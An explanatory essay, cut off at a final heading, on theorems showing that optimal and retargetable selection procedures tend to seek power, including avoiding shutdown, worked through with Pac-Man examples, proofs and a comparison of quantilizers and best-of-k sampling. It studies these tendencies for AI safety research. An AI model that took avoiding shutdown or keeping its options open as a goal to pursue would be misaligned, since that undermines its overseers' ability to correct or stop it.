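# Retargetability and power-seeking: from optimal agents to selection procedures

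## What a selection loop is and why power-seeking theorems might apply to it

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results that formalize an old suspicion that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation and keeps its options open. Alexander Turner and several co-authors proved the first of these theorems for agents that act perfectly. In a sequel, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced perfection with a weaker property, retargetability. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs redirects the behaviour it picks.

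A selection loop is a procedure that generates candidates, scores them with an evaluator, and keeps or reinforces the high scorers, once or repeatedly. Much of machine learning consists of such loops. Their results are rarely optimal, but the evaluator is an input that the designer can change, so they are an obvious place to look for retargetability, a weaker property than optimality.

### Why most goals favour staying alive

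The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other policy.

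In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and runs from ghosts. The states are the possible configurations of maze, player and ghosts. The game's score is one reward function, but others fit the definition equally well. Another might give reward whenever Pac-Man is in the lower left corner, and a third might reward only the "game over" screen.

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, suspected that this worry came from attributing human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, formally published in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied the question without making assumptions about psychology. They fixed an environment, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal for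 most reward functions.

Suppose a ghost stands just to Pac-Man's left. If he goes left, he dies and the game stays on one final screen forever. If he goes any other way, he can still reach thousands of other final screens. If a reward function gives its highest value to the immediate-death screen, dying at once is best. But if we swap that value with the value of a later final screen that Pac-Man can reach only by getting past the ghost, survival is best.

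The same exchange turns every reward function that favours immediate death into one that favours survival, and it never turns two of them into the same one. So among all the reshuffled versions of any given reward function, at least as many favour survival as favour immediate death. "Most" in these theorems refers to this count, which gives each reshuffled version equal weight and doesn't measure how often a designer would write it down.

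Turner and colleagues proved a similar result in general. In environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions also make it optimal to head for the larger set of final states. Designers often represent shutdown as a final state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions such an agent does best to avoid being shut down. The theorem also has milder consequences. For example, a household robot in a room with a vase would tend not to smash it straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer outcomes that the robot could still bring about.

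All this counts as seeking power in the sense used by Turner and colleagues, who take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, for example, is useful for many goals, and physical restraint hinders most. An action is power-seeking when it leads to states from which the agent could do well under many different reward functions. An agent can seek power in this sense without wanting control for its own sake, or wanting anything at all.

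Keeping more options open is an advantage only if the agent gives weight to later rewards. In the small environment that Turner and colleagues use as their running example, one direction leads to more options than the other. If the agent considers only the next reward, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, both directions are equally likely to be better.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its theorems only for finite environments in which the agent sees the complete state, whereas many real tasks hide part of it. The paper also states that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. The restriction to optimal policies is the most awkward of these limits for reasoning about trained systems, because training returns a policy that did well among those it tried, and in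 a large environment it tries only a small fraction of the possible policies.

### The parts of a selection loop

A selection loop has three parts. A generator proposes candidates, each with some probability. An evaluator scores each candidate. A selection rule then uses the scores, for example to keep the best candidate, to keep the top tenth and breed from them, or to make high-scoring behaviour more probable next time.

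A baker trying to improve her bread might run a selection loop without thinking of it as one. Each week she writes out twenty variations on her recipe, bakes and tastes them, and starts the next week from the best. Her habits are the generator, and they make her more likely to try a little more salt than four times the yeast. Her palate is the evaluator. If she judged the loaves by how long they took to go mouldy instead of by taste, the same habits would produce a different bread after a few months.

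In machine learning, the simplest case is best-of-k sampling. A language model (the generator) writes k answers to the same question, a scoring program (the evaluator) rates each one, and the user receives the highest-rated answer. Reinforcement learning fits the pattern less neatly. The training algorithm runs a policy, scores the results with a reward function, and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Each round therefore changes the generator used in the next, and the process ends with a changed generator rather than a single answer.

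Loops differ in selection strength, which is how far the scores can move the result from what the generator would have produced on its own. Best-of-k has no selection strength when k is 1, because the user gets the only answer generated, whichever evaluator is used. When k is 1,000, the evaluator has considerable influence, but no value of k will return an answer that the model had no chance of writing.

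None of these loops has to find the best possible candidate. If power-seeking followed only from optimality, the 2021 theorem would be of little use for studying them.

### A searching agent and a selected one

A selection loop can produce a candidate that avoids being switched off, even if the candidate never reasons about shutdown. In most informal arguments about power-seeking, by contrast, the agent thinks ahead. It notices that being switched off would interfere with its plans, so it picks a plan in which it stays on.

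Two hypothetical Pac-Man players both turn away from a ghost, but for different reasons. The first uses a model of the maze to look several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and heads for the best one. It turns away because it compared the alternatives. The second is a fixed table that pairs each situation with a move. A programmer generated ten thousand such tables at random, ran each of them, and kept the one with the highest score. That table compares nothing as it plays, and it turns away because the programmer selected it over the 9,999 tables that scored lower.

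Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process can produce any element of its search space, gets feedback on how good that element is, and tries again. Earlier attempts do not change how good the later options are, and only the final output matters. The main example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The most basic example is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others, and natural selection is far more powerful than a filter because it repeats. A control process gets a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer using its sensor readings because it cannot fly ten thousand trajectories and keep the best, and each correction affects which corrections remain possible.

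Each kind of process often contains the other. A chess program controls the course of one real game by searching over possible moves before each turn. Conversely, engineers very often find controllers by search, as when they train a neural network in a physics simulation to steer a robot. The product of such a search need not do any searching itself, just as a bottle cap, an example Demski takes from earlier work on learned optimisers, holds water in very well because people optimised its shape, though it runs no optimisation itself. The table-driven Pac-Man player is more like a thermostat than a bottle cap, since it reacts to what happens, but its quality also comes from optimisation done outside it.

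Economics has an earlier example of order that arises outside the agent. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in an auction with programs that bid at random. The market still came close to 100 percent efficiency once a budget constraint stopped the programs from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder credited this largely to the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

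Demski describes selection and control as two clusters, without formally defining them, and some cases are hard to classify. Natural selection counts as selection, for example, but it never stops to deliver a final output. Demski even considers that the two terms may name ways of analysing a system, so that a game-playing program is a selector or a controller depending on the question. The distinction is still useful for reinforcement learning. The field grew out of the problem of an agent that has to do well while it learns, which is a control problem. Today, Demski observes, people very often use its algorithms "to produce effective agents, rather than as an effective agent". Used that way, the algorithm is a selection process and the policy it produces is a controller.

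Keeping options open is useful to a controller because its present move affects its later ones. The baker's loop gains nothing from keeping options open, because a bad loaf on Monday does not make Tuesday's recipes any worse. So if a selection loop has anything to do with power-seeking, we should expect to find it in the policies that the loop outputs. The candidates must also be things that act. A recipe has no future states to keep open, so the question of power-seeking doesn't arise for a loop that selects recipes, however strong its selection is.

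### Changing the target

The word "retargetability" comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which is about physical systems in general. Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Another is a building crew with a blueprint, which will rebuild a few walls if somebody takes them down overnight.

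Optimising systems differ in how easily they can be given a new target. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change leaves it an optimising system but with a different set of target configurations. A robot whose goal is to move a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, since altering a few registers in its memory would make it move the vase somewhere else. The ball is not, because no microscopic change will make it roll to another place. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same edit to its genetic code in every cell.

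Turner adopted the idea but dropped the requirement that the change be microscopic. He requires only that it be confined to one parameter of the procedure that picks the policy, however large that parameter is physically. This helps with selection loops because the evaluator may be a short formula, a large neural network, or a panel of human judges, and replacing any of those is hardly microscopic. Replacing the evaluator still changes only one identifiable part and leaves the generator and the selection rule as they were.

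A selection process can be easy to redirect even when its product is nearly impossible to redirect, as with the selected Pac-Man player. The finished table resembles the tree because it holds no goal that we could edit. To make it pursue a different ending, we would have to rewrite its entries one by one. The process that produced the table is much more like the robot, because if we change the scoring and run the ten thousand tables again, a different table may win.

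Turner and Tadepalli (2022) draw this distinction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, calling retargetability "a property of the policy training process" and power-seeking "a property of the trained policy". A training process maps a parameter to a distribution over policies, since the same reward function can yield different policies on different runs. Each policy, placed in an environment at a starting state, gives a distribution over courses of events. Together, these distributions determine, for each parameter setting, the probability that the trained policy brings about a given kind of outcome. The theorem compares those probabilities as the parameter varies, without needing any account of what goes on inside the policy. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function modifies a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue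 reward.

The evaluator is the natural choice of parameter for a selection loop. Let A be a set of outcomes that a policy can reach without keeping its options open, and B a larger set that it can reach only by keeping them open. Informally, the theorem requires that whenever some evaluator makes the loop favour A, reshuffling that evaluator's scores among the outcomes makes the loop favour B. Does a selection loop meet this condition, and if so, do the policies it produces tend to seek power?

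## The retargetability theorem and its proof

The proof works by counting permutations, which three outcomes are enough to illustrate. Turner and Tadepalli simplify the game so that Pac-Man either goes left into the ghost and dies, or goes right, stays alive, and ends the game by eating an apple or a cherry. The set A contains only death, and the set B contains the apple and the cherry.

### Six permutations of one utility function

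A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways. A procedure that always picks the outcome with the highest utility then chooses as follows.

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry |

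Death wins under two of the six utility functions and a fruit wins under the other four. If we write each function as a triple in the order death, apple, cherry, death wins under (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping the utilities of death and apple in (10, 5, 0) gives (5, 10, 0), where the apple wins. Swapping those of death and cherry instead gives (0, 5, 10), where the cherry wins. The same two swaps turn (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). So each function where death wins yields two where a fruit wins, and all four are different.

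Any three different numbers give the same result. If some of the numbers are equal, there are fewer arrangements. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 have three arrangements, one that favours death and two that favour a fruit. The utilities 10, 10 and 0 also have three. In two of them death shares first place with a fruit, and in the third both fruits beat death, so death never wins outright.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

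The general version replaces the utility function with any parameter θ of any decision procedure. Θ is the set of parameters under consideration, φ is a permutation, and φ·θ is the result of applying φ to θ. The orbit of θ is the set of all its permuted versions, so the six rows above form the orbit of (10, 5, 0). If Θ does not contain every permuted version of θ, Turner and Tadepalli count only the ones in Θ.

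We also need a measure of how strongly the procedure favours each set. Let f(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in B when its parameter is θ, and define f(A | θ) likewise for A. The procedure favours B under θ if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ). The theorem allows f to take any real values, not just probabilities.

A procedure has an orbit-level tendency towards B, with factor n, if the following holds in every orbit:

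(number of parameters with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of parameters with f(B | θ) < f(A | θ))

In the Pac-Man orbit the numbers are 4 and 2, so the inequality holds with n = 2.

This property is demanding because the inequality must hold in every orbit, so a procedure that violates it in even one does not have the tendency. But parameters under which A and B tie are not counted in the inequality, which makes the property weaker than it looks. Turner and Tadepalli show that if a procedure has the tendency, then in each orbit at least n/(n+1) of the parameters make B at least as probable as A. That is two-thirds of the orbit for n = 2 and 500 out of 501 for n = 500, including any ties. As before, this is a proportion of the parameters, not the probability that a designer will choose one of them.

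### Two definitions of retargetability

Under the simpler definition, a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every parameter θ that makes the procedure favour A, the permuted parameter φ·θ makes it favour B.

One of Turner and Tadepalli's toy procedures shows why that matters. Its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and it doesn't use utilities. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and eats a fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 and 2 changes his outcome from death to eating a fruit, so the procedure is simply retargetable.

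If we reverse the rule, so that Pac-Man eats a fruit when the number is 1 and dies otherwise, five of the six parameters lead to death. We can still redirect him from death in each case, by exchanging 2 with 1, 3 with 1, and so on, but each case needs a different exchange. Under a definition that allowed a different permutation for every parameter, this procedure would count as retargetable, and the theorem would be false.

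The stronger definition asks for several permutations. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these requirements:

- Whenever a parameter θ in the orbit favours A, each of the permuted parameters φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours B.
- All of these permuted parameters belong to Θ.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter. If θ and θ′ both favour A, then φᵢ·θ and φⱼ·θ′ are different whenever i and j are.

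If Θ contained only the two utility functions that give death a 10, every swap that keeps Pac-Man alive would produce a utility function outside Θ, and the procedure would not be retargetable. This is why the choice of evaluators in Θ matters later.

The ban on duplicates covers permuted versions of different parameters as well as those of a single one. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli tabulate a function that shows what happens when different parameters can share permuted versions. Its parameter is an arrangement of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The function favours death under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and B under the other three arrangements. Swapping the first two numbers of any arrangement that favours death gives one that favours B, and swapping the first and last gives a different one that also favours B.

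The orbit splits three to three. The ratio appears to be two to one because each arrangement that favours B is counted twice. For example, exchanging the first two numbers of (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does exchanging the first and last numbers of (2, 1, 3).

### The proof

The theorem states that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then it has an orbit-level tendency towards B with factor n.

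To prove the theorem, we take any orbit and let a be the number of parameters in it that favour A. We then apply φ₁ to each of these parameters. The definition of n-retargetability guarantees that the results all favour B and belong to Θ. They also lie in the same orbit, since permuting a permuted version of θ gives another permuted version of θ.

A permutation can be undone, so φ₁ never turns two different parameters into the same one. It therefore produces exactly *a* parameters that favour B. The same is true of φ₂ through φₙ, which gives *n* collections of *a* parameters each.

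Different permutations never produce the same parameter, so no parameter belongs to two of these collections. Together the collections contain n × a different parameters, all of which favour B, so the orbit contains at least that many parameters favouring B. The orbit was arbitrary, so the inequality holds for every orbit, which completes the proof.

With only one permutation, no collisions are possible, so simple retargetability is enough to prove the tendency with factor 1. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this strength for optimal policies in 2021. They also conjectured a stronger version: if going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, it would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove that conjecture too.

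The proof uses only the effect of permuting the parameter, so it can cover procedures that are far from optimal.

The theorem does not cover all procedures. For example, Pac-Man might go left into the ghost whatever his parameter is, a rule Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". This procedure isn't retargetable, because every parameter in the orbit favours A and no permutation leads to one that favours B. It also has no tendency towards B, since the inequality would require 0 to be at least n × 6. B contains twice as many outcomes as A, but this doesn't affect a procedure whose choice never depends on them.

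### Why a larger number of options is not enough

So far, each option has led to one outcome for certain. When the environment involves chance, a policy may make some outcomes more probable than others without guaranteeing any of them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore describe an option as a lottery, which lists the probability of each outcome. If the outcomes are listed in the order death, apple, cherry, then certain death is (1, 0, 0) and a fair coin toss between the two fruits is (0, 0.5, 0.5). A lottery's expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

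Suppose that Pac-Man can still choose certain death, but can no longer choose his fruit. If he goes right, he can only choose between a 30 percent chance of the apple with a 70 percent chance of the cherry, and the reverse. Then

A = {(1, 0, 0)} and B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}

B still has twice as many options as A. But take the utilities 10, 9 and 0 and a procedure that maximises expected utility:

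- If death has utility 10, the better lottery in B is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3, so death wins.
- If death has utility 9, the better lottery is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and death wins again.
- If death has utility 0, the better lottery is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so B wins.

Each case covers two of the six permutations, because swapping the fruits' utilities doesn't affect the result. So death is optimal in four of the six, even though it is the only option in its set.

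The problem would not have appeared with utilities 10, 5 and 0. If death has utility 5, the better lottery in B is still worth 7, so B wins four of the six permutations, as before. Death wins four of the six if the middle utility lies more than 70 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest, because the value of the better lottery in B is only 70 percent of the way from the utility of its worse fruit to that of its better one. An orbit-level tendency has to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit like that of (10, 9, 0) is enough to rule it out.

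The problem is that B contains nothing that resembles certain death. Relabelling the outcomes moves probabilities between them without changing their sizes, so it can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), but never into (0, 0.7, 0.3).

Turner and Tadepalli replace "B has more options than A" with a relation between the sets. B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations of the outcomes, φ₁, …, φₙ, such that each φᵢ is its own inverse, maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B, and leaves the copies made by the other permutations unchanged. In the original game, swapping death and apple turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged. Swapping death and cherry turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 0) unchanged. So B contains two copies of A.

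The copies of A don't have to fill B. If there were two ways to die and five fruits, all of them certain, B would contain two copies of A with one fruit left over. The theorem would then guarantee only a factor of 2, although a maximiser with seven different utilities would favour B by five to two.

This relation is hard to satisfy when options have random outcomes. If one option in A kills Pac-Man with probability 0.37 and gives him an apple otherwise, then each copy in B must contain a lottery with exactly the probabilities 0.37 and 0.63. A small mismatch breaks the formal condition but may matter little in practice. If the two lotteries in B gave Pac-Man his preferred fruit with probability 0.99 instead of 0.7, death would be preferred under four of the six permutations only when the middle utility was more than 99 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest. B would still not be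 guaranteed an advantage in every orbit, but it would have one in almost all of the orbits that anyone is likely to consider.

### Procedures that depend only on expected utilities

Set copies describe the options, but we also need to assume something about the procedure that chooses among them. Turner and Tadepalli make the surprisingly weak assumption that its choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options and on how many options there are. The procedure may prefer high, low or middling utilities, but it treats a utility of 10 the same way whether it belongs to death or to a cherry.

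As a result, if we relabel the outcomes in the options and in the utility function at the same time, nothing changes. Take the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) and the utilities (10, 9, 0). The expected utility is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. If we exchange the first two entries in both, we get the lottery (0.3, 0, 0.7) and the utilities (9, 10, 0), and the expected utility is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 again. Turner and Tadepalli call this invariance under joint permutation. If p(X | u) is the probability that the procedure picks an option in the set X under the utility function u, then

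p(X | u) = p(φ·X | φ·u)

provided that φ does not alter the overall menu of options. That proviso is necessary because the chance of picking an option usually depends on what else is available. With death, apple and cherry on the menu, any swap gives back the same menu. If Pac-Man could also toss a coin between death and the apple, swapping death with the cherry would turn this into a coin toss between the two fruits, which was not on offer.

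Theorem A.13 applies when B contains n copies of A, by permutations that leave the menu unchanged, and the procedure depends only on expected utilities. The procedure then has an orbit-level tendency towards B with factor n, where the orbits are those of all possible utility functions.

The proof shows that such a procedure is n-retargetable. Let u be a utility function under which it favours A, so that p(A | u) > p(B | u), and apply one of the permutations φᵢ to the utilities. By joint permutation, the copy Bᵢ is now exactly as probable as A was before, and A is as probable as Bᵢ was. Since Bᵢ is only a part of B, this gives

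p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(A | φᵢ·u)

Comparing the two ends of the chain, the procedure favours B under φᵢ·u. So each of the n permutations redirects it.

It remains to rule out duplicates. Suppose that u and w both favour A and that two different permutations turn them into the same utility function, so that φᵢ·u = φⱼ·w. Under this shared function, Bⱼ is as probable as A is under w. Undoing φᵢ brings back u and leaves Bⱼ alone, because each permutation leaves the other copies as they were. So Bⱼ is as probable under u as A is under w. But u favours A over the whole of B, and so over Bⱼ, so A is more probable under u than under w. The same argument with u and w exchanged shows that A is more probable under w than under u. This is a contradiction, so there are no duplicates.

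Many procedures meet the assumption, including irrational ones such as picking the outcome with utility closest to 7. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, this rule always picks the outcome worth 5, so it picks death in two of the six permutations, the same number as a maximiser. Best-of-k sampling and quantilizers (which draw at random from a top fraction of the options) also qualify if they draw uniformly from the menu.

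Mixing such procedures doesn't break the symmetry. For example, a Pac-Man that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise utility still treats outcomes with equal utility alike. If the designer is uncertain about the utility function, we can take the parameter to be a probability distribution over utility functions. Turner and Tadepalli show that the common choice rules, including those compared below, still show the tendency when we permute whole distributions instead of single functions.

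### Four ways of choosing

Turner and Tadepalli tabulate how four procedures choose among outcomes with utilities 10, 5 and 0. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with utility. At the temperature of 1 used in their example, an outcome worth 10 is about 148 times as probable as one worth 5. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that reach a threshold, here 3.

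Swapping the fruits' utilities doesn't change Pac-Man's chance of dying, so the six permutations reduce to three pairs. Each entry is the probability that the procedure picks death.

| Death's utility | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | .993 | .5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | .007 | .5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | .000 | 0 |

The maximiser favours death only if death is worth 10, and the minimiser only if death is worth 0. The Boltzmann chooser picks death with probability .993 when death is worth 10 and .007 when it is worth 5. It usually picks the same outcome as the maximiser, and the exceptions are too rare to change which set it favours. All three procedures favour B in four of the six permutations and A in two.

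Each column adds up to 1 because of joint permutation. When death has the 5, its chance of being picked is the same as that of any other outcome when that outcome has the 5. So each column lists the chances of the three outcomes under a single utility function. Averaged over the orbit, all four procedures pick death exactly one time in three, the same as picking uniformly at random. They differ only in how death's chance varies across the permutations.

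This also gives a quick check of the theorem when A has one option and B has two. The procedure favours death only if it picks death more than half the time. At most one of three probabilities that add up to 1 can exceed a half, so death can win in at most one of the three pairs, whatever the procedure does with the numbers.

The satisficer shows that the guarantee can hold even when most permutations are ties. In the two permutations where death is worth 0, death falls below the threshold and both fruits pass, so the satisficer favours B. In the other four, death and one fruit pass, and the satisficer picks each with probability one-half. Two permutations therefore strictly favour B, none favour A, and four are ties. The inequality holds for any n, because 2 is at least n × 0. The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table states that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour B for each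 of the four procedures, but the table's own numbers give only one-third for the satisficer.

At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, and the satisficer behaves like the maximiser. At 0, everything passes, and B is twice as probable as A in all six permutations. At 11, nothing passes, and Turner and Tadepalli's definition assigns probability zero to both sets, so all six permutations are ties and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ n × 0. The satisficer has an orbit-level tendency towards B at all these thresholds, including 11, where it never chooses anything.

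So it is safer to read the theorem as a limit on how many parameters strictly favour A. For a procedure with factor n, the limit is one in n + 1. How many strictly favour B depends on the number of ties, which we have to work out separately for each procedure.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A procedure can meet the condition without responding to its parameter. If Pac-Man ignores his utility function and picks one of the three outcomes at random, he ends up in B with probability two-thirds under every parameter. The definition of retargetability only restricts parameters that favour A, and here there are none, so the procedure satisfies it automatically. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure trivially retargetable.

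A Pac-Man who always eats the cherry also trivially meets the theorem's definition of retargetable. The one who always runs into the ghost does not, though in the everyday sense both are equally hard to retarget. A procedure may therefore be retargetable from A to B because the parameter controls its choices, or because it favours B whatever the parameter. The tendency follows in both cases, but only in the first can we say that a change of goals would have changed the behaviour.

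The condition is also not necessary, and Turner and Tadepalli claim only that it is sufficient. For a counterexample, let the parameters be the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, and suppose a procedure favours death under (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) and favours B under the other four. The orbit splits four to two, which is a tendency towards B with factor 2. To be 2-retargetable, however, the procedure would need two permutations that turn the two arrangements favouring death into four different ones favouring B. Only the three simple swaps send both arrangements to ones that favour B, and any two of these swaps share a result, so together they give only three different arrangements. The procedure therefore has the tendency without being 2-retargetable. If we can't find suitable permutations for a procedure, we can't use the theorem to prove the tendency, but the tendency may still be there.

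Many real procedures are influenced by outcomes' labels but can still be redirected. For example, a maximiser might add 3 points to each fruit's utility before comparing the outcomes. Theorem A.13 does not apply to this procedure, because it treats a utility of 10 for the apple differently from a utility of 10 for death. But the swaps that redirected the plain maximiser also redirect this one, and they still produce no duplicates, so it remains 2-retargetable.

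A leaning towards A is more likely to break the tendency. If the procedure adds the 3 points to death instead, death still wins only when it is worth 10 for the utilities 10, 5 and 0. For the utilities 2, 1 and 0, though, death wins all six permutations, because even a death worth 0 now scores 3. That one orbit is enough to break the tendency over the set of all utility functions. The tendency returns if we restrict Θ to utility functions whose two highest values lie more than 3 points apart. Whether the tendency survives a built-in preference for A therefore depends on how strong that preference is compared with the differences between the permuted utilities.

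## Loops that sample candidates and keep the best

Proposition A.11 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper covers seven ways of choosing from a set of options, including best-of-k sampling and quantilizers, which draw at random from, say, the best tenth. When the options meet the conditions of Theorem A.13, both procedures have an orbit-level tendency towards B with factor n, for any k and any fraction the quantilizer draws from.

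Both results assume uniform proposals, meaning that every option is equally likely to be proposed. Real generators are far from uniform; a language model, for example, gives almost every possible string of text a negligible probability. With a biased generator, whether the tendency survives depends mostly on how strong the selection is.

### Where the proof uses uniformity

The proof relies on invariance under joint permutation (relabelling the options and the utilities together). A maximiser that chooses from the whole menu has this property automatically. Best-of-k sampling chooses from only a random sample of the menu, so invariance also requires the relabelled sample to be as probable as the original.

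Suppose k is 2 and Pac-Man's sample consists of death and an apple. Swapping death with the cherry gives a cherry and an apple. Under uniform draws, each of these samples has probability 2/9. But if the generator proposes death 98 percent of the time and each fruit 1 percent of the time, the first sample has probability .0196 and the second only .0002. The relabelled problem is then different from the original, so the proof fails at this step.

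For quantilizers, uniformity matters because of the cutoff score. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth uses as its cutoff the score above which a tenth of the probability lies, and this depends on how probable each option is. Relabelling leaves the cutoff unchanged if every option is as probable as its relabelled version.

The proof needs only permutations that exchange equally probable options, not full uniformity. Suppose there are two ways to die and four fruits. One way of dying and two fruits have probability 1/4 each, and the other way of dying and the other two fruits have probability 1/12 each. If every swap exchanges common options with common ones and rare options with rare ones, the proof holds with factor 2. But each separate copy of A must then be exactly as probable as A, so the generator has to propose something in B at least n times as often as something in A. The proof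 therefore covers only generators that already favour B before the evaluator has any effect.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, without proof, that their result for quantilizers holds for any base distribution (the distribution that supplies the proposals) in which every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A (Conjecture B.13). This is easy to check when death is the only option in A, B contains any number of fruits, and all the options are certain and have different utilities. If the quantilizer favours death, then death fills more than half of the top-scoring fraction. Exchanging death's utility with a fruit's puts that fruit in death's place in the ranking. The fruit is at least as probable as death, and the options above it are together no more probable than before, so the fruit now fills more than half. Only one fruit can fill more than half, so different swaps never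 lead to the same utility function. The same argument works for best-of-k sampling.

A generator that leans towards A is outside the conjecture, and here the tendency can disappear completely.

### A generator that nearly always proposes death

Most randomly written Pac-Man policies would probably soon run into a ghost. Suppose a generator proposes policies that lead to death with probability .98, the apple with probability .01 and the cherry with probability .01. These numbers and the other Pac-Man calculations below are invented for illustration and don't come from Turner and Tadepalli. The designer draws k policies and keeps the one whose outcome the evaluator ranks highest. There are six possible rankings of the three outcomes without ties.

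- If death ranks first, the loop returns death unless every draw is a fruit, so the probability of death is 1 − .02ᵏ.
- If death ranks second, the loop returns death when the better fruit is missing from the sample and death is not. This has probability .99ᵏ − .01ᵏ.
- If death ranks last, the loop returns it only when every draw is death, which has probability .98ᵏ.

Each case covers two of the six rankings. The table gives the probability that the loop returns death.

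| k | Death ranks first | Death ranks second | Death ranks last | Rankings that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .980 | .980 | .980 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.000 | .904 | .817 | 0 |
| 35 | 1.000 | .703 | .493 | 2 |
| 69 | 1.000 | .4998 | .248 | 4 |
| 300 | 1.000 | .049 | .002 | 4 |

Up to k = 34, no ranking favours B. Even an evaluator that ranks death last mostly selects death, because the sample often contains nothing else. For k from 35 to 68, two rankings favour B, and from 69 onwards four do, which is the two-to-one split that the theorem guarantees for uniform proposals.

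With uniform proposals, the path to this split is quite different. At k = 1 all six rankings favour B, because two-thirds of the draws are fruits. From k = 2 onwards four of them do. (At k = 2, the probability of death is 5/9, 1/3 or 1/9, depending on its rank.)

As selection gets stronger, the result shifts from reproducing the generator's bias to reproducing the count over evaluators, so the effect of stronger selection depends on the direction of that bias. If we reverse the bias, so that death has probability .02 and each fruit .49, all six rankings favour B up to k = 34. From k = 35, the two rankings that put death first favour death. Stronger selection therefore reduces the number of rankings that favour survival from six to four, but no further.

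Whatever evaluator it uses, a loop can favour B only if its sample contains something in B more than half the time. This requires k to be at least about 0.69 divided by the generator's probability of proposing B. If that probability is one in a million, k has to be at least about 693,000. With a smaller k, even an evaluator designed to find B would usually select something else.

### What quantilizers are for

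Quantilizers show why the choice of base distribution matters, because they are designed to use a biased one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to maximisers. Her base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The utility function then favours useful actions, while the base distribution makes bizarre ones, which might include seizing resources, unlikely. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her main guarantee is that drawing from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much harm, in expectation, as following the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much.

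This holds because drawing from the top tenth can multiply the probability of any option by at most ten. With the biased Pac-Man generator, a top-tenth quantilizer can raise the probability of a fruit from 2 percent to at most 20 percent, so it favours death under all six rankings. It favours B under two rankings only once the fraction falls below 4 percent, and under four only once it falls below 2 percent.

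A uniform base distribution lacks this protection. Proposition A.11 is therefore weak evidence against quantilizers as Taylor meant them to be used, with a base distribution that makes power-seeking rare. Their safety depends strongly on how the designer specifies that distribution, as MIRI acknowledges. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Resampling can remove the protection by accident. Suppose that 97 percent of a model's plans do nothing useful, 1 percent are useful and harmless, and two other kinds of plan, at 1 percent each, are useful but require power. A single draw from this base is unlikely to require power. But if a user throws away the useless plans and draws again, each of the other three kinds has a one-third chance of being the plan they keep. The base is then effectively uniform over those three kinds, although the model hasn't changed.

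### Selecting round after round

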